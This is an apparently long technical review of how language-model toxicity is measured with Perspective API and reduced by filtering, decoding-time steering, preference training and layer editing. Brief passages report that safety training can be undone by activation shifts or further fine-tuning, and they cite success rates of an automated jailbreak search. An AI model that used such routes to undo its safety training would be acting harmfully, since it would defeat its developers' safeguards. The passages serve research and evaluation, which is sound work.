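The benchmark uses a threshold of 0.5, well below the 0.8 in Coral's comment plug-in. Papers often give no reason for their choice of threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues note that many don't report it.

The choice of threshold matters most when few texts score high. One candidate in the British election data, Ivan Lewis, received only two tweets with a score above 0.8 but ten above 0.7, and the timing of the abuse looked very different depending on the threshold. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 showed much the same pattern over time as the recalibrated scores. A model that rarely writes anything toxic is more like Lewis's case, because a handful of borderline texts can determine its result.

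### When the scores change but the text doesn't

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving users version numbers to cite. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent, although the paper reports 49. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. Of the 25,000 whole sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,200 still did.

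Part of the change may come from the Transformer model that Jigsaw introduced in 2022, since Gehman's team had used an older kind of network. Nobody outside Jigsaw can confirm this. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw calibrated each new model mainly to keep 0.8 as a useful cut-off for moderators. If so, researchers who counted texts above 0.5 were relying on a part of the scale that Jigsaw had less reason to keep stable.

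Many papers compare new continuations with the prompts' original labels. Pozzobon and colleagues showed that this understates toxicity. When they rescored only the continuations of five models, measured toxicity fell for both groups of prompts. When they also rescored the prompts, it rose again, especially for the toxic group. This is probably because about 10,000 borderline prompts had moved to the non-toxic group. These prompts were less toxic than the rest of the toxic group but more toxic than the rest of the non-toxic group, so moving them raised the average in both groups without any change to the texts.

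The team then rescored the published results of HELM. HELM takes 1,000 prompts from the benchmark, has each model write five continuations per prompt, and reports the fraction that are toxic as its main figure. Rescoring changed this fraction for 13 of the 37 models and changed the rank of 24, where models are ranked from least to most toxic.

| Model | Original toxic fraction | Rescored toxic fraction | Original rank | New rank |
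|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 0.096 | 0.096 | 30 | 32 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |

One model rose 12 places in HELM's toxicity ranking with exactly the same text, and another fell three places although its own score did not change. HELM had been running for only about six months. The least toxic models hardly moved. Many of them came from Cohere, whose researchers wrote the paper.

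The jump of 12 places overstates the change, because many models had nearly equal toxic fractions. After rescoring, 27th and 34th place differed by only 0.006. With 5,000 continuations and a toxic fraction near 0.1, each figure has a standard error of at least 0.004 from chance alone, so ranks in the middle of such a table would mean little even if Perspective had never changed.

Changing scores are a particular problem for claims of progress. A team that develops a way to make models less toxic often compares its new scores with scores copied from older papers. Newer versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, so the new method could look better than it was. One method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2 percent to 23.6 percent within months of publication, without any change to the text. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained such a large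 shift.

One recommendation is that researchers publish their models' continuations with the scoring date, and rescore old text before comparing it with new text. A benchmark like HELM could also keep a fixed set of sentences and rescore it whenever a new model is added. If those scores changed, the benchmark's maintainers would know that the older results were out of date. Rescoring requires Perspective, so it will no longer be possible when the service closes.

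### One classifier in every role

RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective scores to help choose its sentences, to sort the prompts and to grade the continuations. It also used them to choose the training data for one attempt to make GPT-2 less toxic, keeping the 2 percent of documents with the lowest scores. Hartmann and colleagues call such an arrangement circular evaluation and trace it through much of the field, where researchers trained models on labels from Perspective and then used Perspective to grade the results.

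When the same classifier filters a model's training data and scores its output, the classifier's mistakes can look like improvements in the model. Suppose the classifier gives "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score and a polite stereotype about gay men a low one. The filter removes the first sentence from the training data and keeps the second. The trained model then writes fewer sentences like the first but continues to write sentences like the second. Its toxicity score improves, although a human reader might find the model worse than before.

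In the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, Perspective tends to give higher toxicity scores to texts that are more likely to be in African-American English. Gehman and colleagues estimated that likelihood from each text's vocabulary and found that its correlation with Perspective's scores was 0.16 for the prompts and 0.21 for the human continuations. These correlations are weak, and some of the high-scoring texts may really have been abusive. Still, the team warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove text by Black authors, and that a classifier's biases limit any conclusion about a detoxification method it is used to test.

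Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. A 20-token continuation normally fits within that limit, but a developer filtering long web pages would get a score for only the opening of each page and might keep or delete the whole page based on that score.

Using different classifiers to filter and grade a model's output only partly makes the grading independent. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier to block toxic output so that the same tool wouldn't do both. But they trained it on Civil Comments, a dataset from Jigsaw, which also develops Perspective, so the two classifiers probably share some misjudgements. They still used Perspective to filter the training data because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. That is a sensible way to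 get a good score, but it is a poor test of whether the score is accurate.

A circular test can still detect a real improvement. If Perspective classifies most insults correctly, a model that stops insulting people will be less toxic and will also score lower. In Welbl's study, human toxicity ratings did fall along with the scores. But the score alone doesn't show how much of the drop comes from reduced toxicity and how much comes from avoiding harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

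### What researchers still use, and what the archive can save

RealToxicityPrompts is six years old and covers only English. PolygloToxicityPrompts, a similar benchmark from 2024, covers several languages. It uses Perspective, whose scores aren't comparable across languages, so it is more reliable for comparing two models in Hindi than for comparing one model's results in Hindi and German.

Researchers still used Perspective to evaluate language models in 2025 and 2026. Hartmann and colleagues list several recent papers that did so, including *Multilingual Blending* (2025), on safety tests that mix languages, and *Aligned Probing* (2026), which relates toxic behaviour to a model's internal workings. These academic papers don't show how many AI companies still report Perspective scores for their newest models. Finding that out would require a survey of the companies' technical reports.

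The archive that Hartmann and colleagues released in 2026 contains 198,231 scored records from RealToxicityPrompts and 847,420 from PolygloToxicityPrompts. The team submitted about 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026, and Perspective returned scores for 95.7 percent of them. Most of the failures were texts in languages that Perspective doesn't support. Each record includes the time of the request and six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat.

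Developers can use these scores to check where a new classifier differs from Perspective on millions of existing texts. Researchers can also count how many texts no longer count as toxic when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, or compare the 2026 scores for RealToxicityPrompts with those from 2020 and 2023.

The archive leaves out the texts, partly for legal reasons and partly to avoid spreading abuse. Users have to fetch each text from the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer exist. The archive also can't recover the scores that earlier versions of Perspective would have given. Jigsaw never published version numbers, so the time of each request is the closest substitute.

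A researcher could train a new classifier to predict the archived scores, then use it to grade a new model's continuations. Its scores would probably be close to Perspective's on text that resembles the archive, but after Perspective closes nobody could check how much they differ on other text. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison, and grading new text with human labels where possible or with open classifiers whose calibration researchers have checked.

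## How toxicity scores are used to change a model

Developers can use toxicity scores to delete high-scoring documents before they train a model, train a finished model further on low-scoring text, steer it while it writes, or discard answers that score too high. They can also reward the model for low scores, or find and weaken the parts of it that produce abuse. The damage from a classifier's mistakes depends on the method. If the classifier wrongly flags "I am a gay man", a data filter deletes one document, while a steering method can make the word "gay" rarer in everything the model writes.

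### Filtering the training data

A filter changes only the text that a model learns from, usually by deleting documents that score above a threshold. Some developers use cruder tools than toxicity scores. Google filtered T5's training data with lists of banned words, and DeepMind used SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, for Gopher and Chinchilla (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023).

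To measure the effects of filtering, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on different versions of C4, a large cleaned collection of web pages. Each version left out documents that Perspective scored above a certain threshold. The team then ran the models on RealToxicityPrompts, tested how well they recognised toxic text, and had them answer questions on unrelated subjects. The last two columns give average changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

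| Text removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output on non-toxic prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | 49.6 | +1.4% | +1.7% |

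The strictest filter cut toxic output by more than half, but the model also became worse at recognising toxicity. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples, where results in the last two rounds fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Results on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, fell by less than one point. A threshold of 0.5 looks like a better trade-off, since toxic output fell by 28 percent and recognition by only 1.8 percent.

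Perspective did the filtering, and RealToxicityPrompts normally uses it for grading too, so part of the drop in toxic output may come from the model avoiding harmless text that Perspective flags. The recognition tests don't have this problem because their labels don't come from Perspective.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered models may have done worse at question answering because they had less text to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed 27 percent of C4 with a filter for low-quality writing, question answering improved by 1.2 percent. Removing the least toxic 8 percent also improved question answering.

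The toxicity filter seems to have removed useful text. In both C4 and the Pile (a collection of books, code, papers and web pages), documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average and had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books were among the best-written parts of the Pile but also the most toxic, because novels contain swearing and sex. A filter that deletes whole documents can remove an entire novel because of a few pages of dialogue. It can also remove text about minorities. Jesse Dodge and colleagues linked the filtering that produced C4 itself to a loss of terms for groups that often face discrimination.

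A developer can also keep the toxic documents and label them. In 2023 Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues put Perspective's score in front of each training text, as in "toxicity: 0.1", and then prompted the trained model with "toxicity: 0". The model still learns from the abusive text, but also learns which label goes with it. If the classifier gives harmless text about gay people a high score, the text stays in the training data, but the model learns to avoid the subject when prompted for low toxicity.

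### Further training on low-scoring text

Filtering only helps if a developer trains a model from scratch, which few research groups can afford to do. Continuing to train a finished model on text with low toxicity scores costs much less. Researchers call this domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT. The extra training adjusts the model's parameters to predict the chosen text better, which makes the model's own writing more like that text.

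Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents from the 2 percent that Perspective scored lowest for toxicity. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be flagged as toxic fell from 48 percent to 23 percent on non-toxic prompts, and from 88 percent to 59 percent on toxic ones. They also trained a copy on toxic documents, which raised the chance on non-toxic prompts to 77 percent. The effect of further training therefore depends on the choice of text.

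Simpler methods reduced toxicity much less. Banning a list of swear words and slurs brought the figure for non-toxic prompts down only to 43 percent. Training on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic brought it to 44 percent. A third method used labelled documents to learn how strongly each word is associated with non-toxic text, then made the strongly associated words more likely in every context. This brought the figure to 39 percent.

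In domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), classifier errors affect which text the developer chooses. If Perspective gives writing about gay people or in African-American English (AAE) toxicity scores that are too high, the lowest-scoring 2 percent of text will contain less of it, and the model will become less likely to produce it. That change lowers the model's toxicity score when the developer also uses Perspective to evaluate it.

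### Steering the choice of each word

A developer who can't retrain a model can still influence each word it writes. At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its weight by about 2.7 relative to the other tokens.

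Plug and Play Language Models, or PPLM, changes the model's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, before the model calculates the logits. A small classifier estimates toxicity from the activations. PPLM calculates a small change that would lower the estimate and applies it up to ten times before the model chooses a token. This slows the model down. In tests reported in *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), the largest GPT-2 took 0.06 seconds per token alone and 3.1 seconds with PPLM.

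Any error in the small classifier changes the activations in the wrong direction, and PPLM's results have varied widely. Gehman and colleagues found that it lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48 to 17 percent. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) retrained the classifier for a larger GPT-2 and found that the probability fell only from 52.0 to 51.8 percent. Gehman's team sampled fewer continuations per prompt, but that can't explain the whole gap. The method may depend heavily on its settings or on the classifier.

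**GeDi** gets its estimate of toxicity from a second, smaller language model. Krause and colleagues trained this model on comments marked with a code for toxic or non-toxic, so it can predict the next token under either code. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a text is non-toxic. Let c stand for non-toxic, c̄ for toxic, and x₁…xₜ for the text up to and including a candidate token:

P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) P(x₁…xₜ | c) / [P(c) P(x₁…xₜ | c) + P(c̄) P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)]

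GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for the candidate by this estimate, raised to a power ω greater than 1:

new weight of xₜ = P_LM(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × P(c | x₁…xₜ)^ω

Suppose ω is 2 and both codes are equally likely so far. The main model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.10 and "teacher" 0.05. The small model gives "idiot" 0.02 under the non-toxic code and 0.08 under the toxic one, so the estimate for "idiot" is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. For "teacher", the small model gives 0.03 and 0.01, so the estimate is 0.75. The new weights are 0.10 × 0.2² = 0.004 for "idiot" and 0.05 × 0.75² = 0.028 for "teacher". "Idiot" started out twice as likely as "teacher" and is now about one seventh as likely.

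Krause and colleagues adjust the estimate for the length of the text and remove some of the candidates with the lowest estimates. An ordinary classifier would have to run separately on every candidate in a vocabulary of more than 20,000 tokens. GeDi gets estimates for all of them by running the small model twice, once for each code. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token.

GeDi's small model learned from Jigsaw's contest comments, split evenly between toxic and non-toxic. This even split strengthens the link between identity terms and toxicity. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, about a tenth of all comments were toxic, compared with about 58 percent of those containing the word "gay". If toxic comments had made up half of the data, the figure for "gay" would have been about 93 percent. The contest comments also came from Wikipedia, so the small model probably learned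 from similar proportions.

**DExperts** uses two extra models. Liu and colleagues trained an "expert" on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are a token's logits in the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, then

new logit = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

This is the same as multiplying the token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling. The weight α sets how strongly the two extra models influence the result, and the team set it to 2.

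After "You are an", the word "idiot" might have a main logit of 2, an expert logit of 1 and an anti-expert logit of 3. Its new logit is then 2 + 2 × (1 − 3) = −2, so its weight falls by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

DExperts can also make a harmless sentence such as "I am gay" less likely. Suppose that for "gay" after "I am", the main logit is 2 and the expert's is 1 again, and the anti-expert's is 2 because the comments it learned from mention gay people unusually often. The new logit is 2 + 2 × (1 − 2) = 0. Suppose "tall" also has a main logit of 2, but the expert and anti-expert agree on it, so its logit stays at 2. "I am gay" and "I am tall" were equally likely before, but DExperts makes "I am tall" about seven times as likely as "I am gay".

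The logits in this example are invented, but the anti-expert's training data could easily produce such a gap. That data came from Civil Comments, where 28 percent of comments about homosexual people were toxic, compared with 8 percent of comments overall. Comments about homosexual people were therefore about 4.5 times as common among toxic comments as among non-toxic ones. If the two models' predictions for "gay" matched that ratio, an α of 2 would cut the word's weight by a factor of 4.5², or about 20. The context should reduce this effect, since few abusive comments begin with "I am gay".

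The bias in this case comes from human-labelled comments, not from a classifier's scores. A developer who used Perspective to pick the anti-expert's training text would add Perspective's errors.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using Perspective to score the generated text for toxicity. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model. Higher values usually mean less fluent writing.

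| Method | Prompts with a flagged continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 52.0% | 25 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 33 |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 31 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32 |

DAPT was the only method here that used Perspective to select its training text, and it still did worse than GeDi and DExperts. Using Perspective both to select training text and to score outputs therefore didn't decide the ranking. However, GeDi and DExperts both learned from comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled, so they may share some of Perspective's errors.

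Both teams also used human judges. Krause and colleagues had annotators rate 100 texts from each model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and GeDi's main version lowered the average from 1.45 to 1.17. In the DExperts study, raters compared random pairs of continuations and judged the DExperts one less toxic than GPT-2's 10 percent more often than the reverse. This smaller advantage isn't comparable with the fall from 52.0 to 12.8 percent, which was measured on the worst of 25 continuations. A single random continuation is less likely to be toxic, so many of the pairs probably differed little in toxicity.

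GeDi and DExperts need only the main model's predictions, while PPLM also needs access to the network's internals. Liu and colleagues used DExperts on GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an API that showed the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The toxicity probability fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent. They also found that about 650 toxic comments were enough to train an anti-expert that roughly matched GeDi. This makes it easy to build an anti-expert for one community's idea of toxicity, but with so few examples, a handful of mislabelled comments could have a large effect.

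### Discarding answers that score too high

Developers can also check the finished text without changing how the model generates it. The classifier scores each answer, and the system replaces any answer above the threshold with a new attempt. Alternatively, the model writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the lowest score.

The classifier in the earlier example catches 90 percent of toxic text and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless text. If 40 of a model's 1,000 answers are toxic, the system discards 36 of them and about 10 harmless ones. About 954 answers remain, 4 of them toxic, so the toxic share falls from 4 percent to about 0.4 percent. But if the developer grades the remaining answers with the same classifier and threshold, the measured toxicity is zero, and it would be zero even if the classifier caught only a tenth of the toxic answers.

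The false positives occur mainly in text about certain subjects. If the classifier flags half of all harmless answers about gay people, a user who asks about gay history will get answers from the other half, which will tend to leave out the words that trigger the classifier. Returning the candidate with the lowest score can be worse. In the invented scores from the AUC example, "I am a gay man" got 0.70 and "Gay men can't be trusted around children" got 0.20, so a system choosing between them would return the attack on gay men.

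### Training on rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, while discarding only selects from answers it already writes. The model produces an answer, a scoring program gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward were 1 minus the toxicity score, "I am a gay man" would get 0.30 and the attack on gay men would get 0.80. Over many rounds, the model would drift towards any text that the classifier scores low, including kinds of hostility the model had rarely produced before.

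In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences between answers. Errors then come from the people and from the model's imitation of them, as with a toxicity classifier. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs consisting of a preferred answer and a rejected one. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β[(change in log-probability of the preferred answer) − (change in log-probability of the rejected answer)])

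where each change is relative to the model before training, β controls how far the model may move, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For detoxification, the developer can pair a toxic continuation with a harmless one of the same prompt. If a classifier decides which is which, each of its mistakes trains the model in the wrong direction.

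A model can satisfy this formula by making abuse less likely than the alternative, without losing the ability to write it. Andrew Lee and colleagues looked for this difference inside a network in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Li, Chen and colleagues, they found that the model had learned to bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text, but preference training had not removed it, and a simple shift in the model's activations brought the toxic output back. This description is probably accurate, since Martin Wattenberg is an author of both papers, but it is not independent.

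Anyone who releases a model's parameters lets users change its activations or train it further. A low toxicity score after DPO shows only how the model behaves before such changes. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in which further training, even with no harmful purpose, could largely remove a model's safety training.

### Finding and weakening toxic components

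If the mechanism survives preference training, an obvious response is to find it and weaken it directly. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, tried this on five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their first method runs a model on toxic and neutral prompts and calculates the average activations in each layer for both. The score of layer ℓ is the sum of the absolute differences:

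S(ℓ) = sum over neurons of |average on toxic prompts − average on neutral prompts|

The method then multiplies the output of the highest-scoring layers by a number below 1 while the model writes. A high-scoring layer responds strongly to toxic prompts, but that doesn't prove it causes toxic answers. A model might need the same layer to recognise an insult and reply politely. Researchers could test this by weakening the same number of randomly chosen layers and comparing the results.

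Beniwal and Singh's second method permanently edits the parameters so that a layer subtracts a "toxic direction" whenever its input resembles the average toxic input. They argue that neutral inputs pass through unchanged, but this is true only if neutral inputs have nothing in common with the average toxic input. That is unlikely, since both come from ordinary sentences.

The results were evaluated with two guard models, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, instead of Perspective. Each cell below gives the values before and after the edit, in that order.

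| Model and edit | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 5 layers, strength 2 | 0.4%, 0% | 28.2%, 24.8% | 30, 31 |
| Llama 3.2, 5 layers, strength 5 | 2.2%, 1.0% | 37.8%, 32.2% | 22, 25 |
| TinyLlama, 10 layers, strength 2 | 4.4%, 3.0% | 44.6%, 29.8% | 18, 19 |
| Llama 3.2, 10 layers, strength 20 | 2.2%, 0% | 39.8%, 0% | 22, 9,297 |

Both judges give the last row a perfect score, but Beniwal and Singh point out that this is only because the model no longer writes coherent text. Anyone going by toxicity scores alone would pick this edit as the best. An equally strong edit to Gemma also ruined its writing, but PolyGuard's toxicity figure rose by 21 points.

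The TinyLlama result is the most convincing. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 answers. If there were 500, Llama Guard's figure for Gemma fell from two answers to none. Chance could then easily explain the drop in PolyGuard's figure for Gemma, but not TinyLlama's fall from 44.6 to 29.8 percent.

The two guard models' scores also sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Beniwal and Singh edited the attention components, which pass information between the words of a text, Llama Guard's scores improved and PolyGuard's got worse. They think PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers, but they had no human ratings to check which scores were right.

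Researchers have also had little success finding a single place where toxicity is stored. In one small model, Qwen 2.5, the strongest differences were in early layers, while the second method pointed to late layers in Llama 3.2. Beniwal and Singh conclude at one point that toxicity is spread across components, but their closing section suggests that it is localised.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, use a model's own layers in roughly the way that DExperts uses its extra models. The final layer of a network normally predicts the next token, but a program can also read a prediction from any earlier layer. DSCD combines the predictions of a "toxic" layer T, a "safety" layer S, which is the one that differs most from T, and a "hallucination" layer H, which differs most from the final layer E:

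q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T

new logit = log(q_E / q_B)

The new logit is high for tokens that score high in the final layer but not in the combination. The method selects only from tokens with a fairly high probability in the final layer, which helps keep the text fluent.

On a version of Llama 2 without safety training, DSCD raised the average share of safe answers from 36 percent to 51 percent. Ordinary further training on examples raised it to 72 percent, and combining the two raised it to 75 or 76 percent. On the standard chat version, DSCD raised the share from 58 to 66 percent. DINM, an earlier method that edits the parameters of the layer it identifies as toxic, raised it to 95 percent but reduced fluency more than DSCD did.

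A classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, labeled these answers. The test consists of harmful requests, and an answer counts as toxic if it complies. Polite instructions for building a weapon would count as toxic here but get a low toxicity score from Perspective, so these percentages can't be compared with the ones for GeDi or DExperts.

### Whether to filter toxic text at all

The research on internal mechanisms has led researchers to reconsider what to put in the training data. If later training only suppresses a model's representation of toxicity, a clearer representation might be easier to suppress. Li and colleagues argue that developers should therefore leave some toxic text in the data, so that the model forms a clearer representation.

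They start from the idea that a network stores concepts as directions in the space of its activations. It has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if concept i overlaps with no other concept and 1 if another concept lies along the same line. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for informal speech, pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it more formal. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, entanglement fell when a rare kind of sequence became more common in the data, so adding toxic examples to the training data should reduce this overlap.

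To test this on real text, Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters, using the open Olmo design. They trained each model on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected toxic text better in the model with the most 4chan data, by about one percentage point on average.

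The team then steered each model by shifting its activations away from the toxic direction in the 30 components where that direction was clearest, and scored the output with Perspective. The loss column measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so it rises when a method damages the model. The rows are sorted by loss, which makes it easier to compare models with similar damage.

| Training data | Steering | Loss | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts |
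|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 2.60 | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 2.62 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| C4 only | Weak | 2.63 | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 2.65 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| C4 only | Medium | 2.72 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| C4 only | Strong | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 3.23 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

On ToxiGen, the model with 4chan data does much better at any given loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage is smaller and shrinks with stronger steering, from roughly 4 points at a loss of about 2.65 to about zero at 2.85. The ToxiGen result should be read with some caution, because its prompts tend to elicit hostility without slurs, which Perspective tends to miss.

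The DPO results give stronger support. After DPO on general preference data, the C4-only model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10 percent 4chan data scored 27.5 and 13.0 at almost the same loss. Fine-tuning on example answers showed the same pattern, but the differences were only about 2 points. The benefits shrank beyond 10 or 15 percent 4chan data, and the team recommends that developers find the right amount by experiment.

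These results fit those of Longpre and colleagues better than the paper's title suggests. Both teams found that toxic training data makes a model better at recognising toxicity and more likely to produce it. However, Longpre's team measured toxic output from models that had not been detoxified after training, while Li's claim concerns models that had. Both papers support filtering toxic training data if a developer plans no later detoxification.

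A developer who plans to reduce toxicity after pretraining mainly needs to know whether the change can be undone. Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the model trained without it. If preference training only bypasses the toxic mechanism, anyone who reverses that training gets the more toxic model back. With filtering, users can't restore what the model never learned, although they could train it on 4chan themselves. This risk is smaller for a company that keeps its model's parameters private.

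Li and colleagues tested an attack that automatically searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 prompts for the model trained on data that included 4chan, and on 46 percent for the model trained only on C4. The difference could be due to chance. The 4chan model had also lost more of its general ability, so it may have complied less often because it was worse at following instructions of any kind.

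The experiment also doesn't isolate toxicity as the cause. 4chan differs from C4 in slang, format and topic as well as abuse, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of friendly forum chat. C4 also contains some toxic text, although Li and colleagues call it completely clean. In Longpre's experiment, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 removed 24 percent of it. Li's experiment still compares some toxic text with very little, but it can't show what would happen with none. Both teams also used models that are tiny by current standards, so the best amount of toxic text could be quite different for a large one.

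The evidence supports the conclusion that removing toxic text can make later detoxification harder, and that developers should test for this instead of assuming that cleaner data is better. It doesn't support the stronger claim by Li and colleagues that they have definitively answered the question of filtering. Developers of open models haven't clearly moved toward more or less filtering. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) describes toxicity filtering with a classifier as a common addition to the standard removal of duplicates and low-quality pages, and cites work from 2024 as an example. That filtering is common doesn't settle how strict the filters should be.

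## What human raters find after detoxification, and what the models lose

Researchers have mostly judged detoxification by classifier scores, with small human checks on the side. In 2021, a DeepMind team compared the two more thoroughly and also measured what the models lost. Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and detoxified it in three ways:

- They filtered the training data with Perspective, removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter kept only 22 percent of the documents.
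- They filtered the output with a separate classifier. The system wrote up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- They steered the model with PPLM as it wrote.

When the team combined the strictest data filter with the output filter, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one flagged continuation in 25 fell from 44 percent to 1 percent. For toxic prompts, it fell from 87 percent to 8 percent.

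Welbl and colleagues' best result on non-toxic prompts was 1 percent, which they describe as a 17-fold improvement on the best earlier method's 17 percent. The 1 percent is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 34. In a summary on DeepMind's website, they suggested that they had exhausted this way of measuring progress.

### Human ratings fell with the scores

The team prepared 300 continuations for each version of the model, and at least three of 49 annotators rated each continuation. High-scoring continuations had become rare, so the team included more of them and weighted the ratings to compensate. Annotators chose among "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" and "not sure". The team counted the first two as 1 and the third as 0, dropped the few "not sure" answers, and averaged the rest.

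Annotators saw both the prompt and the continuation, and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity. Their instructions gave the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", in which the harmless-looking phrase "in nice houses" completes an insult. A classifier that scores only that phrase can't recognise the insult, so some of the disagreement between people and Perspective arises because only the annotators had the prompt.

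The average human toxicity rating fell as the interventions became stronger, largely in line with Perspective's average score. This is the study's best evidence that detoxification worked, because human ratings would not have fallen if the model had only learned to avoid harmless text that Perspective flags.

The human ratings are also imperfect. Agreement between annotators was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, and they were unsure how to rate sarcasm, quoted insults, discriminatory political opinions and news about violence. One continuation described a man killed by a motorbike; three annotators called it non-toxic, two called it toxic and two were unsure. About 62 percent of the annotators said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

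### Most of the remaining high scores were wrong

The averages obscure a disagreement between Perspective and human raters over texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. For the standard model, human ratings of these texts were fairly close to Perspective's scores. After strong detoxification, Perspective's average score for such texts was still around 0.85, but the average human rating fell to near zero, so most of them were false positives.

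Some of the texts with high toxicity scores had no visible connection to abuse. A description of a Belgian-style beer scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95. Others mentioned minorities. For example, a text recommending a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break" scored 0.80.

The evidence is most limited for the strongest intervention, because Welbl and colleagues found only three samples in the highest score band when they combined all three methods. The trend across several interventions is more convincing than the figure for that combination.

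A classifier can produce this pattern without getting any worse. If a share b of outputs is toxic, and the classifier flags a share r of the toxic outputs and a share f of the harmless ones, then

precision = b × r / [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are toxic. Suppose the classifier detects 80 percent of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones.

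| Toxic share of outputs | Toxic outputs flagged, per 1,000 | Harmless outputs flagged, per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 5% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 20 | 17% |

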